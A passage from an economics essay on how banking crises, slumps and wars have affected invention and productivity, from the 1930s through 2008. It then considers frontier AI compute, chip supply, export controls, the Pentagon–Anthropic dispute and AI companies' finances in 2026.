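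For each county, Nanda and Nicholas divided the number of bank suspensions from 1930 to 1933 by the number of banks in 1929. They then compared companies' patents before and after 1930 in counties with more and fewer suspensions. Weak local demand could have hurt both banks and companies, so they focused on publicly traded companies, which mostly sold nationwide. They also compared each company with others in its industry.

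After 1930, publicly traded companies in counties with one standard deviation more bank distress took out about 7 per cent fewer patents. The reduction was 19 per cent in industries that depended heavily on outside finance, and there was no clear effect in other industries. Companies that needed outside finance also produced fewer patents that started a new line of work. This contrasts with Manso and colleagues' finding that companies explore more in recessions, and suggests that companies need money to explore.

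A further check used a 1906 census of churches. Counties divided among many denominations later had more bank failures, perhaps because people who trusted each other less were quicker to withdraw their savings. Religious divisions in 1906 are unlikely to have affected company research in the 1930s except through bank failures, and this method also linked bank failures to fewer patents.

The national damage was limited because few companies faced both problems. About 46 per cent were in counties with above-average distress, but only 13 per cent were also in industries that needed a lot of outside finance. The worst-hit companies had begun to catch up by the end of the decade. Publicly traded companies, which made up 13 per cent of the sample but held 45 per cent of its patents, also did better than private ones. Du Pont spent more than $1 million on synthetic fibres between 1931 and 1934,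 and by 1937 products that had not existed before 1929 made up 40 per cent of its sales.

### Independent inventors

In the 1920s most American patents belonged to independent inventors, who worked outside any company and either sold their patents or tried to start a business. They seldom borrowed from banks and instead used their own savings or money from wealthy people nearby, whom they often met through local bankers.

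*Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation* (Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti, 2022) compares counties where at least one bank suspended business between 1930 and 1933 with other counties in the same state. Independent patenting followed similar trends in both groups before 1930. After that, it fell 13 per cent more in the counties with bank suspensions, and the gap remained in every decade for the next 70 years.

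The loss of local investors seems to have reduced independent patenting more than weak sales did. The fall was also larger where farmland had lost more of its value, which would have hurt wealthy landowners, but not where unemployment was higher or retail sales had dropped further. Young and inexperienced inventors suffered most, since they had less money and reputation to rely on.

Large companies in harder-hit counties took out about 6 per cent more patents relative to those elsewhere. The increase was greatest among young and inexperienced inventors, the same kinds of people who had stopped patenting on their own. Babina and colleagues infer that large companies hired some of the inventors who could no longer find backers. New companies, like independent inventors, patented less.

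National totals moved the same way. Independent patents fell from 227,000 in the 1920s to 133,000 in the 1930s, while company patents rose from 156,000 to 172,000, so the total fell by a fifth. The Depression did not cause all of this shift, because research was already becoming more expensive and more dependent on teams, which favoured companies. The comparison between counties supports the narrower conclusion that the financial collapse sped up the shift, but it cannot show how many years later independent invention would have declined without the collapse.

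### How both accounts can be true

Productivity grew fast in the 1930s even though independent inventors suffered badly, partly because its level in 1941 depended more on the spread of earlier inventions, such as electric motors and lorries, than on new ones. Bakker and colleagues estimate that shops and wholesalers alone accounted for more than a quarter of TFP growth between 1929 and 1941. An inventor who gave up in 1932 would have made little difference to productivity in those trades by 1941.

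The lost patents were also mostly less important ones. Babina and colleagues found that the number of independent patents fell more in harder-hit counties, but the total citations those patents later received did not. In Chicago's county, where the banking crisis was especially severe, inventors filed 29 per cent fewer patents in the 1930s than in the 1920s, yet the 1930s patents received 34 per cent more citations over the following decades. Some of that rise may reflect better citation records for later patents, a problem the comparison between counties largely avoids.

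Large companies also made up for some of the loss, but probably not all of it. Citations are a poor guide to unpatented ideas, and a county that lost its network of inventors and investors may also have lost companies that would have started there decades later. Such losses would not appear in productivity figures for 1941.

### Did the slump cause the progress?

Field attributes part of the progress to luck. He judged that the advances in chemicals, long-distance communication, electrical machinery, structural engineering and aviation were largely independent of the Depression. Many of them relied on company laboratories that had been growing since before 1929.

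The railways are the clearest case of hardship leading to better methods, but Bakker and colleagues estimate that they account for only about 0.12 percentage points of the 1.86 per cent yearly growth in total factor productivity. Recessions can also raise average productivity by closing weak plants, as happened in the car industry. Field thinks the return to fuller employment before the war would have reversed much of this gain.

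Road building continued through the Depression at a somewhat slower pace. The stock of roads grew by 6 per cent a year between 1925 and 1929, and by 4.3 per cent a year from 1929 to 1941. Much of the money for public works came from programmes to create jobs, but the earlier growth makes it hard to credit the slump with starting the road building.

The longer record also suggests that the Depression was not a strong cause of progress. In the series from Bakker and colleagues, TFP growth rises from 1.63 per cent a year in the 1920s to 1.86 in the 1930s, 1.98 in the 1950s and 2.21 from 1960 to 1973. If the Depression had been a strong cause, growth should have jumped in the 1930s and slowed afterwards. The rise looks more like a long wave of new technology that continued through the Depression. The Depression may still have slowed that wave, because private firms bought little new equipment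 in the 1930s, and new methods often arrive with new machines.

Evidence from other countries also counts against the idea that a slump alone is enough to speed technological progress. Germany's slump was about as deep as America's, but output per hour in German manufacturing fell from 60 per cent of the American level in 1909 to 45 per cent in 1936. The First World War and its aftermath explain some of that decline. Bakker and colleagues put more weight on lasting American advantages: a well-educated workforce, heavy spending on company research, and strong competition in a large home market. Cartels often protected German firms from such competition.

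## The 2008 financial crisis

American productivity grew quickly through the bank failures of the 1930s but slowly after the crisis of 2008. Total factor productivity in the advanced economies rose by about 1 per cent a year before the crisis and 0.3 per cent after it, according to figures that Duval, Hong and Timmer (2017) presented with *Financial Frictions and the Great Productivity Slowdown*. Some economists blame the crisis, which left many firms unable or unwilling to pay for new methods. Others think the slowdown had begun by about 2005, as the gains from computers and the internet ran out, and would have continued without a crisis.

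### Productivity and research spending

In *The Disappointing Recovery of Output after 2009*, Fernald, Hall and colleagues (2017) compared the American recovery up to 2016 with the three before it. After allowing for the depth of the recession, they found that business output per person grew 1.8 percentage points a year more slowly than in those recoveries, leaving a total shortfall of 13.5 per cent. Weak TFP growth accounted for nearly 1 point a year of the gap. Most of the rest came from a fall in the share of adults who had or wanted a job, partly because the baby-boom generation was retiring.

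Productivity growth had less room to fall in Europe. According to *Does Disappointing European Productivity Growth Reflect a Slowing Trend?* (2020), European total factor productivity growth was already low just before the crisis, and European economies had stopped catching up with the United States after the mid-1990s.

*Growth, Slowdowns, and Recoveries* (Bianchi, Kung and Morales, 2014) reports that American R&D investment fell by 3.4 per cent between the end of 2007 and the middle of 2009, while physical investment fell by 29.7 per cent. The European Union's research spending rose from about 1.8 per cent of GDP in 2007 to about 2 per cent in 2012, partly because GDP hardly grew. Germany kept raising its research spending, while Spain's fell for several years after 2010. A general collapse of research therefore cannot explain the slowdown. The crisis more likely did its damage by delaying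 the use of new technology, or by cutting research in particular firms.

### Slower adoption of new technology

Anzoategui, Comin and colleagues (2019), in *Endogenous Technology Adoption and R&D as Sources of Business Cycle Persistence*, looked first at how recessions affect the spread of inventions. They collected data on 26 technologies, from tunnel kilns to CT scanners, that spread through British or American industry between 1947 and 2003. For each, they calculated the ratio of firms that used it to firms that did not, and how fast that ratio grew. When GDP per head was 1 per cent below its usual path, the ratio's annual growth rate was about 3.7 percentage points lower.

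Suppose half the firms in an industry use a new machine, so the ratio of users to non-users is 1, and this ratio normally grows by 25 per cent a year. After a normal year the ratio is 1.25, and 56 per cent of firms use the machine. If GDP is 3 per cent below its usual path, the ratio grows by only about 14 per cent, and 53 per cent of firms use it.

The data end before 2008, but British surveys cover three internet technologies, such as selling online. The speed at which firms adopted them fell by 75 per cent in the recession and later settled about 10 per cent below its average.

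Anzoategui and colleagues then estimated a model of the American economy in which companies spend money both to invent technologies and to adopt them. In a financial panic, investors want safe assets, so companies must offer a higher return to raise money, and they spend less on both. The effect is worse when the central bank has already cut interest rates to zero and cannot cut them further. By 2015 American TFP had fallen about 8 percentage points relative to its trend since 2005. In the model, weaker invention and slower adoption account for about 6 of these points. Before the recession the decline came mainly from research producing fewer new technologies for the money, and afterwards mainly from companies adopting them more slowly.

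Firms can make up for slow adoption later. In a hypothetical example, inventors produce 10 technologies a year and firms adopt a fifth of the 50 waiting each year, so the number waiting stays at 50. If a crisis halves the adoption rate for five years, firms adopt about 30 technologies instead of 50, and the number waiting rises to about 70. If the rate then returns to a fifth, firms make up two-thirds of the shortfall in the next five years. If inventors had instead produced 20 fewer technologies, there would be no extra backlog to adopt later. In Anzoategui and colleagues' model, the stock of unused technologies reached its highest level after the recession, so they thought productivity growth could pick up if demand did.

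Anzoategui and colleagues inferred the rate of adoption from the model because nobody measures it for the whole American economy. As a check, they used the fees that companies paid for university inventions. These fees had not recovered by 2014, but they began to fall around 2006, before the crisis. The choice of trend also matters, because a trend line that includes the boom of the late 1990s makes any return to ordinary growth look like a loss.

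### Firms with debts to repay

Evidence from individual firms depends less on such a model. When Lehman Brothers failed, banks became reluctant to renew loans, and firms that happened to have large debts falling due were in trouble. Duval, Hong and colleagues (2020) found in *Financial Frictions and the Great Productivity Slowdown* that firms with weaker finances before the crisis had lower TFP growth for years after it.

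In their 2017 working paper, Duval and colleagues compared TFP growth in the five years before and after the crisis at about 135,000 firms in 15 countries, many of them small European firms. Within the same country and industry, a firm whose debt due within a year was 10 percentage points higher as a share of sales lost an extra 0.9 percentage points of TFP growth a year. The loss was larger in countries where the cost of insuring banks' debts had risen most, a sign that banks there were in worse trouble. Firms with weaker and stronger finances had grown equally fast before 2008, and the gap that opened afterwards had not closed by 2013. Financially weaker firms also cut research, training and other intangible investment by more than their rivals did.

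By the working paper's rough calculation, credit problems explain 37 per cent of the fall in TFP growth within firms, or about a third in the published version. The calculation assumes that firms with no debt falling due lost nothing through the credit shortage. The estimate would be too low if these firms lost customers as the economy weakened, and too high if they won customers from weaker rivals. It also leaves out the effect of workers moving between firms. Foster and colleagues found that such moves raised American productivity less than usual in this recession.

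As a check, Duval and colleagues repeated the comparison for the recession after the technology crash of 2000, when there was no banking crisis, and found no statistically significant effect. This is limited evidence that the two recessions differed, because the estimate for debt falling due was about 0.7 points, not far below the 0.9 for 2008, though too imprecise to rule out zero.

### A damaged bank and indebted inventors

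German firms offer a cleaner test because Germany had no housing bust. Huber (2018), in *Disentangling the Effects of a Banking Crisis*, studied Commerzbank, which made about 9 per cent of loans to German borrowers outside the financial sector. The bank lost heavily on American mortgage securities, Lehman Brothers and Icelandic banks. Its equity capital, which absorbs losses, fell by 68 per cent between 2007 and 2009, and it cut lending to German customers even though its income from them was still rising.

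Afterwards, firms that depended entirely on Commerzbank employed 5.3 per cent fewer people than similar firms in the same county that did not use the bank. Among firms that already held patents, patenting grew about 55 percentage points less between 2005–08 and 2009–12 at those that depended on the bank. The drop came only at the end of the period, which fits the roughly two years that a patent usually takes.

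Whole counties that relied more on Commerzbank also suffered. By 2012 output per worker was about 1.8 per cent lower in counties with one standard deviation more dependence on the bank, and TFP was about 1.3 per cent lower, though the TFP figure is rough because there are no county statistics on capital. Commerzbank might have had more customers in places that were about to decline anyway, so Huber used a county's distance from the bank's former bases to predict its dependence. The Allies broke up the bank after the Second World War, and for some years it ran its business from Düsseldorf, Frankfurt and Hamburg, opening more branches near those cities. Distance from the nearest of the three still predicts how much a county relies on the bank.

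Firms in research-intensive industries lost jobs when similar firms nearby depended on Commerzbank, even if they did not borrow from it themselves. Gross and Sampat found the reverse around wartime laboratories, where inventors gained from having others in the same field close by.

The damage outlasted the credit shortage. Firms stopped reporting trouble with loans after 2010, but the affected counties had not begun to catch up by 2012, when the data end. Counties hurt by the collapse of exports in the same recession recovered in less than two years.

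The crisis also affected inventors through falling house prices. Bernstein, McQuade and Townsend (2021), in *Do Household Wealth Shocks Affect Productivity?*, compared inventive workers at the same American firm and in the same metropolitan area whose houses had lost different amounts of value. Those who lost more became less productive, and their work was worth less to the firm. The firm's credit and the city's economy cannot explain the difference, because the workers shared both. The comparison does not show how much of the national slowdown came from such losses.

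### A slowdown that began before the crisis

Fernald and colleagues accept that the recession was very costly but deny that it caused the slow productivity growth. One statistical method dates the slowdown in American TFP, adjusted for the business cycle, to early 2006, and others put it earlier. Economists had begun to notice it by 2007, before the recession could have affected their figures. By 2016 unemployment was back to normal and the ratio of capital to output had returned to its trend, so neither idle workers nor missing investment could explain why output was still low.

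Their preferred explanation is that information technology had stopped transforming business. Companies reorganised around computers and the internet from the mid-1990s, which raised productivity unusually fast for about ten years, and then productivity growth returned to normal. An earlier paper by John Fernald had found the slowdown in industries that made information technology or used it heavily, as this explanation predicts.

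Equitable Growth's *I Draw a Different Message from John Fernald's Calculations than He Does* (2014) used Fernald's own figures to dispute his conclusion. He estimated that American potential output, what the economy could produce with its labour and capital normally employed, grew by 3.2 per cent a year from 2003 to 2007 and by only 1.45 per cent a year afterwards, so the largest change came with the recession. But retirements and weak investment could lower the growth of potential output without any change in technology, so the figures do not settle the argument about TFP.

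The timing of the productivity slowdown can rule out the crisis as the cause of any decline that came before it, but cannot show how much of the later decline it caused. For example, if TFP grew by 1.5 per cent a year until 2005, by 1 per cent in 2006 and 2007, and by 0.4 per cent after that, the crisis could not have caused the first drop. It could have caused all of the second if growth would otherwise have stayed at 1 per cent, or none of it if the fading computer boom would have slowed growth that much anyway.

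A productivity slowdown that began before the crisis could also be the delayed result of an earlier shock. Anzoategui and colleagues attribute part of the weak productivity growth of 2005–07 to research becoming less productive after the 2001 recession, since new technologies take years to affect measured productivity.

The fading computer boom affected firms both with and without debts falling due, so it cannot explain why those with debts falling due did worse. But comparing the two groups cannot show how much the fading boom slowed productivity growth in both. Much of the best firm-level evidence also comes from Europe, while the best evidence that the slowdown began before the crisis comes from the United States. Fernald, Inklaar and Ruzic (2023), in *The Productivity Slowdown in Advanced Economies*, concluded that it is hard to separate the crisis from a common downward trend, but that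 the timing of the American slowdown suggests the trend was important. The two explanations are compatible, because if credit problems account for about a third of the slowdown within firms, most of it still has other causes.

### Innovation after other banking crises

*Financial Crises and Innovation* (2020), by Bryan Hardy and Can Sever, compares patenting by industry in many countries for up to ten years after financial crises. After banking crises, patenting fell more in industries that rely on outside finance. ITIF (2020), a Washington think tank, puts the extra fall at 9.3 per cent over four years. Hardy and Sever found no such difference after currency crises, so the extra fall seems to come from the loss of bank credit rather than from economic trouble in general. Nanda and Nicholas found the same pattern among American companies in the 1930s.

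The losses can last more than ten years, according to Central Banking's *Financial crises harm innovation*, a report on the paper. The paper's data run from 1976 to 2006, as one of its authors noted in a comment on Marginal Revolution's *Crisis Innovation* (2020), so the results do not depend on the 2008 crisis. But the results come from comparing industries within a country, so they may overstate the national loss.

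*Banking Crises and Investments in Innovation* (Peia, 2017) found that bank distress lowers investment in innovation more than other investment. The American figures for 2008 seem to contradict this, since physical investment fell much further than research, but they are national totals that include large companies able to pay for research from their own profits.

A fall in patenting does not always mean an equal loss of useful invention. In *Bank regulation, lending and patenting*, Krzyzanowski and Walz studied the effects of European regulators making some large banks raise their capital ratios in 2011. Firms with less finance took out fewer patents, but the quality of those patents improved, presumably because they dropped their weakest projects first. Babina and colleagues found something similar among American independent inventors in the 1930s.

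### The technology crash of 2000–2002

Between March 2000 and October 2002 the Nasdaq share index, which included most American technology companies, lost more than three-quarters of its value. The banks came through largely unharmed, and the recession of 2001 was short and mild. Research nevertheless suffered more than it did after 2008, as the figures from Bianchi and colleagues show:

| Change in US investment | 2001 recession | 2007–09 recession |
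|---|---|---|
| Research and development | −7.0% | −3.4% |
| Physical investment | −2.5% | −29.7% |

Companies can borrow to buy buildings and machines, but young technology companies have little to offer as security, so they pay for research by selling shares. A fall in share prices therefore reduces spending on research, while a banking crisis reduces spending on construction and equipment.

American venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies, cut their investment from about $100 billion in 2000 to about $20 billion in 2003. Established companies also spent less on research. Anzoategui and colleagues found that 19 of the 29 industries with the largest research budgets reduced them between the peak of the boom and 2002, with cuts of about 20 per cent in both computers and software.

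Bianchi and colleagues used a model to estimate the separate effect of each kind of shock. In the model, the shortage of share finance alone produces most of the slowdown in knowledge growth that began in 2001. The 2008 credit shortage produces the collapse in physical investment, and a fall in TFP because companies made less use of technology they already had. They conclude that, for its size, the 2001 recession did more harm to long-run growth than the 2008 one. Without the monetary and fiscal stimulus after 2008, investment and the use of technology recover much more weakly in the model.

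Anzoategui and colleagues interpret the same events differently. Patents per researcher fell after 2001, which suggests that research had become less productive. If so, investors had some reason to stop funding it, and disappointing technology was partly a cause of the crash rather than a result of it. Research budgets had also risen very fast during the boom, so some of the projects companies cancelled may have been poor. Neither model can show how many good projects companies also cancelled.

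Debt did play a part in telecommunications. In the late 1990s companies borrowed heavily to lay far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed at the time. Several went bankrupt, including Global Crossing in January 2002 and WorldCom that July, but the cables stayed in the ground. Suppose a company borrows $100 million at 10 per cent a year to lay a cable that costs $3 million a year to run. It needs $13 million a year from customers. If it fails and a new owner buys the cable for $10 million, the new owner needs only $4 million a year to earn a 10 per cent return, and can sell capacity at less than a third of the price.

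Cheap fibre-optic capacity was available when online video began to spread in about 2005. The investors who paid for it lost most of their money, and the country might have gained more if they had invested elsewhere. The glass fibres were unusual in lasting for decades, whereas the lasers and switches at either end went out of date within years, and later owners had to replace them before they could use the cables fully.

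## How far the evidence carries over to frontier AI development

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time and the work of building them. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which now belongs to the rocket company SpaceX, probably have the most computing power for this work. Computing power, or compute, is their main input besides people. They use it to train models, run them for customers and test new ideas. It comes from specialised chips in large data centres, and researchers often measure it in H100-equivalents, after a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022.

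None of the historical studies covers AI, so applying their findings to it requires inference. Published estimates cover some of the quantities this inference depends on, such as how fast compute is growing and how large a state-run programme could become.

### How much a government could add

OSRD could spend 10 to 100 times what the American government had spent on research before the war because that amount was so small. No government could do that for AI now. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year, equal to about 3 per cent of US GDP, so a tenfold increase would take about 30 per cent.

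Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimated how large a training run the American government could carry out by the end of 2027 if it pooled private companies' compute. They assumed that it would spend 0.8 per cent of GDP a year, or about $244 billion. That was NASA's share of GDP at the peak of the Moon programme, and twice the Manhattan Project's peak share. They estimated that a 100-day run could use about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations (their two methods gave 1.2 × 10²⁹ and 3 × 10²⁹). This is about 10,000 times what OpenAI used for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, and about two years ahead of the existing trend. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought that gas-fired plants already on order could supply this power.

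Most of that gain comes from pooling, because the assumed budget is about what American companies would have spent anyway, judging by Nvidia's sales trend. Berg and Ho calculate that pooling alone would multiply the compute behind the largest project by four or five, which would bring larger models forward by about a year. Private spending has since grown far beyond the budget they assumed. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together expect capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, though some of it has nothing to do with AI.

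War orders also raised productivity in aircraft plants, mostly in those already short of capacity. AI companies are short of computing capacity even without a war. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30 per cent in 2026 because compute was scarce. According to its *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute could do nearly 1.8 times as much of this work. This looks a little like Ilzetzki's "learning by necessity", but some of the improvement may come from chips better suited to the task, and Epoch AI did not test whether scarcity caused it. If scarcity does help, a government order would mostly replace private demand with public demand, because compute is already scarce.

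### What pooling gains and what a chip shortage costs

By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the top five developers together used less than half. The rest went to smaller AI companies, recommendation systems, scientific models and other uses. Suppose a government moves one project from 10 to 50 per cent of the country's compute. The project gains a factor of five, once. The number of months of normal growth this is worth is:

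months = 12 × log 5 ÷ log (yearly growth factor)

The answer depends on which growth rate counts as normal. The first rate below is from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, and the other two are from Epoch AI's May article.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Value of a fivefold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for training the largest language models | 5× | 12 months |
| OpenAI's total compute, 2024 and 2025 | 4× | 14 months |
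| The world's stock of AI compute, 2025 | 3× | 18 months |

The first row is close to Berg and Ho's estimate of about a year. The project cannot repeat the gain, because at most one doubling remains after it reaches 50 per cent.

A fall in chip supply has a different effect. A hypothetical country has 100 units of compute. Companies would normally add 200 units this year, and additions would then grow 2.5-fold a year, Epoch AI's growth rate for the compute of newly sold chips. If supply stops growing, additions stay at last year's 80 units. The table compares a project that keeps its 10 per cent share with one that receives 50 per cent, ignoring wear on old chips.

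| Years from now | 10% share, normal supply | 50% share, normal supply | 50% share, supply stops growing | 50% share, no new chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 30 | 150 | 90 | 50 |
| 2 | 80 | 400 | 130 | 50 |
| 3 | 205 | 1,025 | 170 | 50 |

With no new chips, the pooled project falls behind an ordinary project in a peaceful world during the second year. If chip supply stops growing, it falls behind in the third. The damage depends on whether growth resumes. If supply halved once and then grew 2.5-fold a year from the lower level, the country would end up only about nine months behind its old path. Pooling gives a one-time gain, so it can't make up for a lasting end to growth in chip supply, which would put the country further behind each year.

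Because compute is only one source of progress, five times as much compute does not produce five times as much progress. Berg and Ho note that companies usually work up to a very large training run through smaller trial runs, which take time whatever the budget. The project's gain would also come at others' expense, as in the example of radio and textiles. Other laboratories would lose the compute for their own ideas, and the country would lose some of the benefit of trying several methods at once, which OSRD deliberately paid for. Customers, whose payments help to buy the next chips, would lose service.

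### Chips from Taiwan

Bombed cities and factories usually recovered because people survived and the machines they needed were still on sale somewhere. The second condition may not hold for frontier AI. TSMC manufactures the main AI chips that Nvidia, Google and Amazon design, and most of its advanced production is in Taiwan. Berg and Ho warn that a war over Taiwan would make it less likely that Nvidia could supply a national AI project, although it would also give the government more reason to start one.

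Replacing the factories would take years. TSMC announced a plant in Arizona in 2020 and began volume production there at the end of 2024, with its own experienced engineers and no war in progress. AI chips also need advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and high-bandwidth memory, a fast type. An older report, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, found that these were the tightest limits on chip production at the time.

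American synthetic rubber is the closest historical case, but chipmaking depends much more on practical experience. In that respect it is more like the ammonia process, which American firms needed nearly a decade to copy. A chip shortage would be easier to withstand than a rubber shortage in one respect, because tyres wear out quickly, while Google expects its servers to last six years. If Taiwan's output were lost, compute would stop growing, but companies would keep most of what they already had.

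Federle and colleagues estimated neutral countries' output losses from their imports from the war zone, measured as a share of GDP. This method would probably understate a war's effect on AI, because AI chips are a small share of what the United States buys but have no substitute.

### China and the export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. In the past, blocked trade led people to develop substitutes when they had a large market, time, and knowledge to build on. China has the market and a good deal of the knowledge. Its chipmakers, led by Huawei, sell their own AI processors but cannot buy the most advanced equipment for making them.

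Some of the response was to get around the controls. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the pattern consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Smugglers also got around Napoleon's blockade through southern Europe, and French cotton spinning grew least where smuggling was easiest.

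Chinese engineers also learned to use less compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model in 2024 on about 2,000 H800s, a version of Nvidia's chip with slower connections between chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the first export rules, and the United States barred its sale to China in October 2023. DeepSeek's engineers reorganised the calculations so that the chips had less data to exchange. This fits the theory of directed technical change, as did the advance of energy-saving technology after the oil shocks. But DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies with far more chips can use them too.

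The controls have not left China far behind at building models. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) for cybersecurity tasks came from the Chinese company Z.ai and scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. This does not show how much effect the controls had, because nobody knows how large the gap would have been without them. If Chinese companies could otherwise have matched the leaders, the controls might have slowed them considerably.

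Napoleon's blockade gave France a lasting cotton industry that stayed behind Britain's. By analogy, export controls on chips may speed the growth of China's chip industry while leaving its chips behind the best. This inference rests on one industry two centuries ago, and Chinese firms are trying to copy a technology that improves much faster than cotton spinning did.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

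Wartime governments redirected research by paying for it. In 1940, OSRD's predecessor conceded on patents when companies refused its terms. A dispute in 2026 tested how much influence the American government has over a frontier AI company.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to the Pentagon's terms. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that he threatened either to cut ties and declare the company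 a "supply chain risk", or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to adapt its model to military needs. The 1950 act lets the president direct private companies' production for national defence.

Anthropic refused, and the government excluded the company instead of compelling it. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to AP's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026), and Hegseth announced the designation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no American company had publicly received such a penalty before, according to TechInformed's *Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply chain risk after safeguards dispute*.

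Courts disagreed about the Pentagon's action against Anthropic. According to *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026), a judge in California blocked the ban in March, but an appeals court in Washington let the designation stand in April, partly because the country was at war. In August the California court found the Pentagon's action illegal. In September the Washington court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing military work.

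Anthropic could refuse in large part because the whole Pentagon contract was worth about 1.2 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives that revenue as $16.28 billion, up 1,300 per cent. Frontier AI companies are already in the position Intel was in when it refused to join the Pentagon's chip programme.

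The government could also do without Anthropic. In Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, a Pentagon official said that xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work and that other companies were close to doing so. Because the laboratories were competing, no single company could hold out for its conditions, and the government had less reason to force any of them to accept its terms.

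The dispute is a limited test of wartime redirection. It concerned the terms on which the military could use an existing model, and the government never asked Anthropic to change its research or give up compute. The war was also far away and did not require general mobilisation. In a war that threatened the United States directly, the government might well use the Defense Production Act, which it invoked more than 100 times during the COVID-19 pandemic, by Berg and Ho's count. Directing chips and electricity to one company would be a familiar use of such powers, but it is less clear that they could make unwilling researchers build a better model.

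### The Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. For the United States this was another war fought abroad, and countries fighting abroad lost no output on average in Federle and colleagues' data.

AI spending did not fall. In January, before the war, the four large companies in Fitzgerald's count planned at least $640 billion of capital spending for the year, and by July they planned $720 billion to $745 billion. The planned total slipped slightly in October only because other companies were late delivering data-centre capacity to Microsoft. Spending in the third quarter was 84 per cent higher than a year earlier.

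Companies can spend more without getting more compute, because a war can raise the price of energy and materials. The Gulf supplies both to chipmakers. Before the war Qatar produced about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories need for cooling and other steps. It also exported large amounts of liquefied gas, and Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel. A shortage severe enough to stop factories should have reduced chip shipments, but Epoch AI found that Broadcom, which helps Google produce its AI chips, shipped about 65 per cent more of those chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Across all makers, the compute of newly sold chips was still growing about 2.5-fold a year in late October.

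A disruption could take time to show up because factories hold stocks of materials and sign long contracts. Nobody can observe how fast compute would have grown without the war, either. Still, the evidence suggests that a war affects frontier AI far more by disrupting the few places that make its chips than by disrupting the economy in general.

### A financial crisis

The 2008 crisis most hurt firms that depended on credit, and the 2000–2002 crash most hurt firms that depended on selling shares. Frontier AI now depends on both kinds of finance. Anthropic and OpenAI raise money from investors, while Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory belong to companies that make large profits from advertising.

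Profitable parent companies used to pay for their data centres from their own income, but that is ending. In the third quarter of 2026, three of the four largest spenders had negative free cash flow, meaning their capital spending exceeded the cash their businesses generated (王 2026, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*).

| Company | Free cash flow, third quarter 2026 | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
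| Amazon | −$33.5 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | $170 billion |

Part of Alphabet's shortfall came from a European Union fine and from building up stocks of chips for sale. But after the results its shares fell 12.6 per cent, their largest one-day fall since the company went public. The credit-rating agency S&P expects the free cash flow of six large companies, including these four, to be negative in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029. In July, FactSet (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were turning to debt, share sales and leases.

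Epoch AI calculated in June that the capital spending of five such companies was growing by about 70 per cent a year and their operating cash flow by 23 per cent. It also estimates that a dollar buys 49 per cent more chip performance each year. These rates allow a rough calculation of how a credit crisis would affect the growth of compute. If spending grows by 70 per cent a year, the compute added each year grows by a factor of 1.70 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5, which matches the observed rate.

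| What happens to spending | Growth in new compute per year | Compute bought per year, after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing by 70% a year | 2.5× | 16 times today's |
| Grows only as fast as cash flow, 23% | 1.8× | 6 times today's |
| Stops growing | 1.5× | 3 times today's |

This extrapolates from published rates and assumes all the spending goes on chips. Companies' cash flow would probably also grow more slowly in a crisis. Even so, the parent companies could keep buying more compute each year without outside money, and all five were still profitable in June.

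The laboratories that rely on investors have more to lose, though Anthropic has large cash reserves. Its stock-market prospectus showed that it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, and that its cash flow was positive in the first half of the year (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Its share sale in November was the largest in history, at $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Including a private sale, it raised $119.5 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, 2026), at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion instead of the $2 trillion people had once expected.

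That would give Anthropic roughly $250 billion, before expenses and anything it has spent since the filing. But Kahn reports that it has promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, much of which it must pay for whether or not it has customers, and that chip leases bring the total to as much as $750 billion. Many of its customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Its position therefore somewhat resembles that of the telecommunications companies that borrowed to lay cables in the 1990s, except that its demand has so far grown much faster than its costs.

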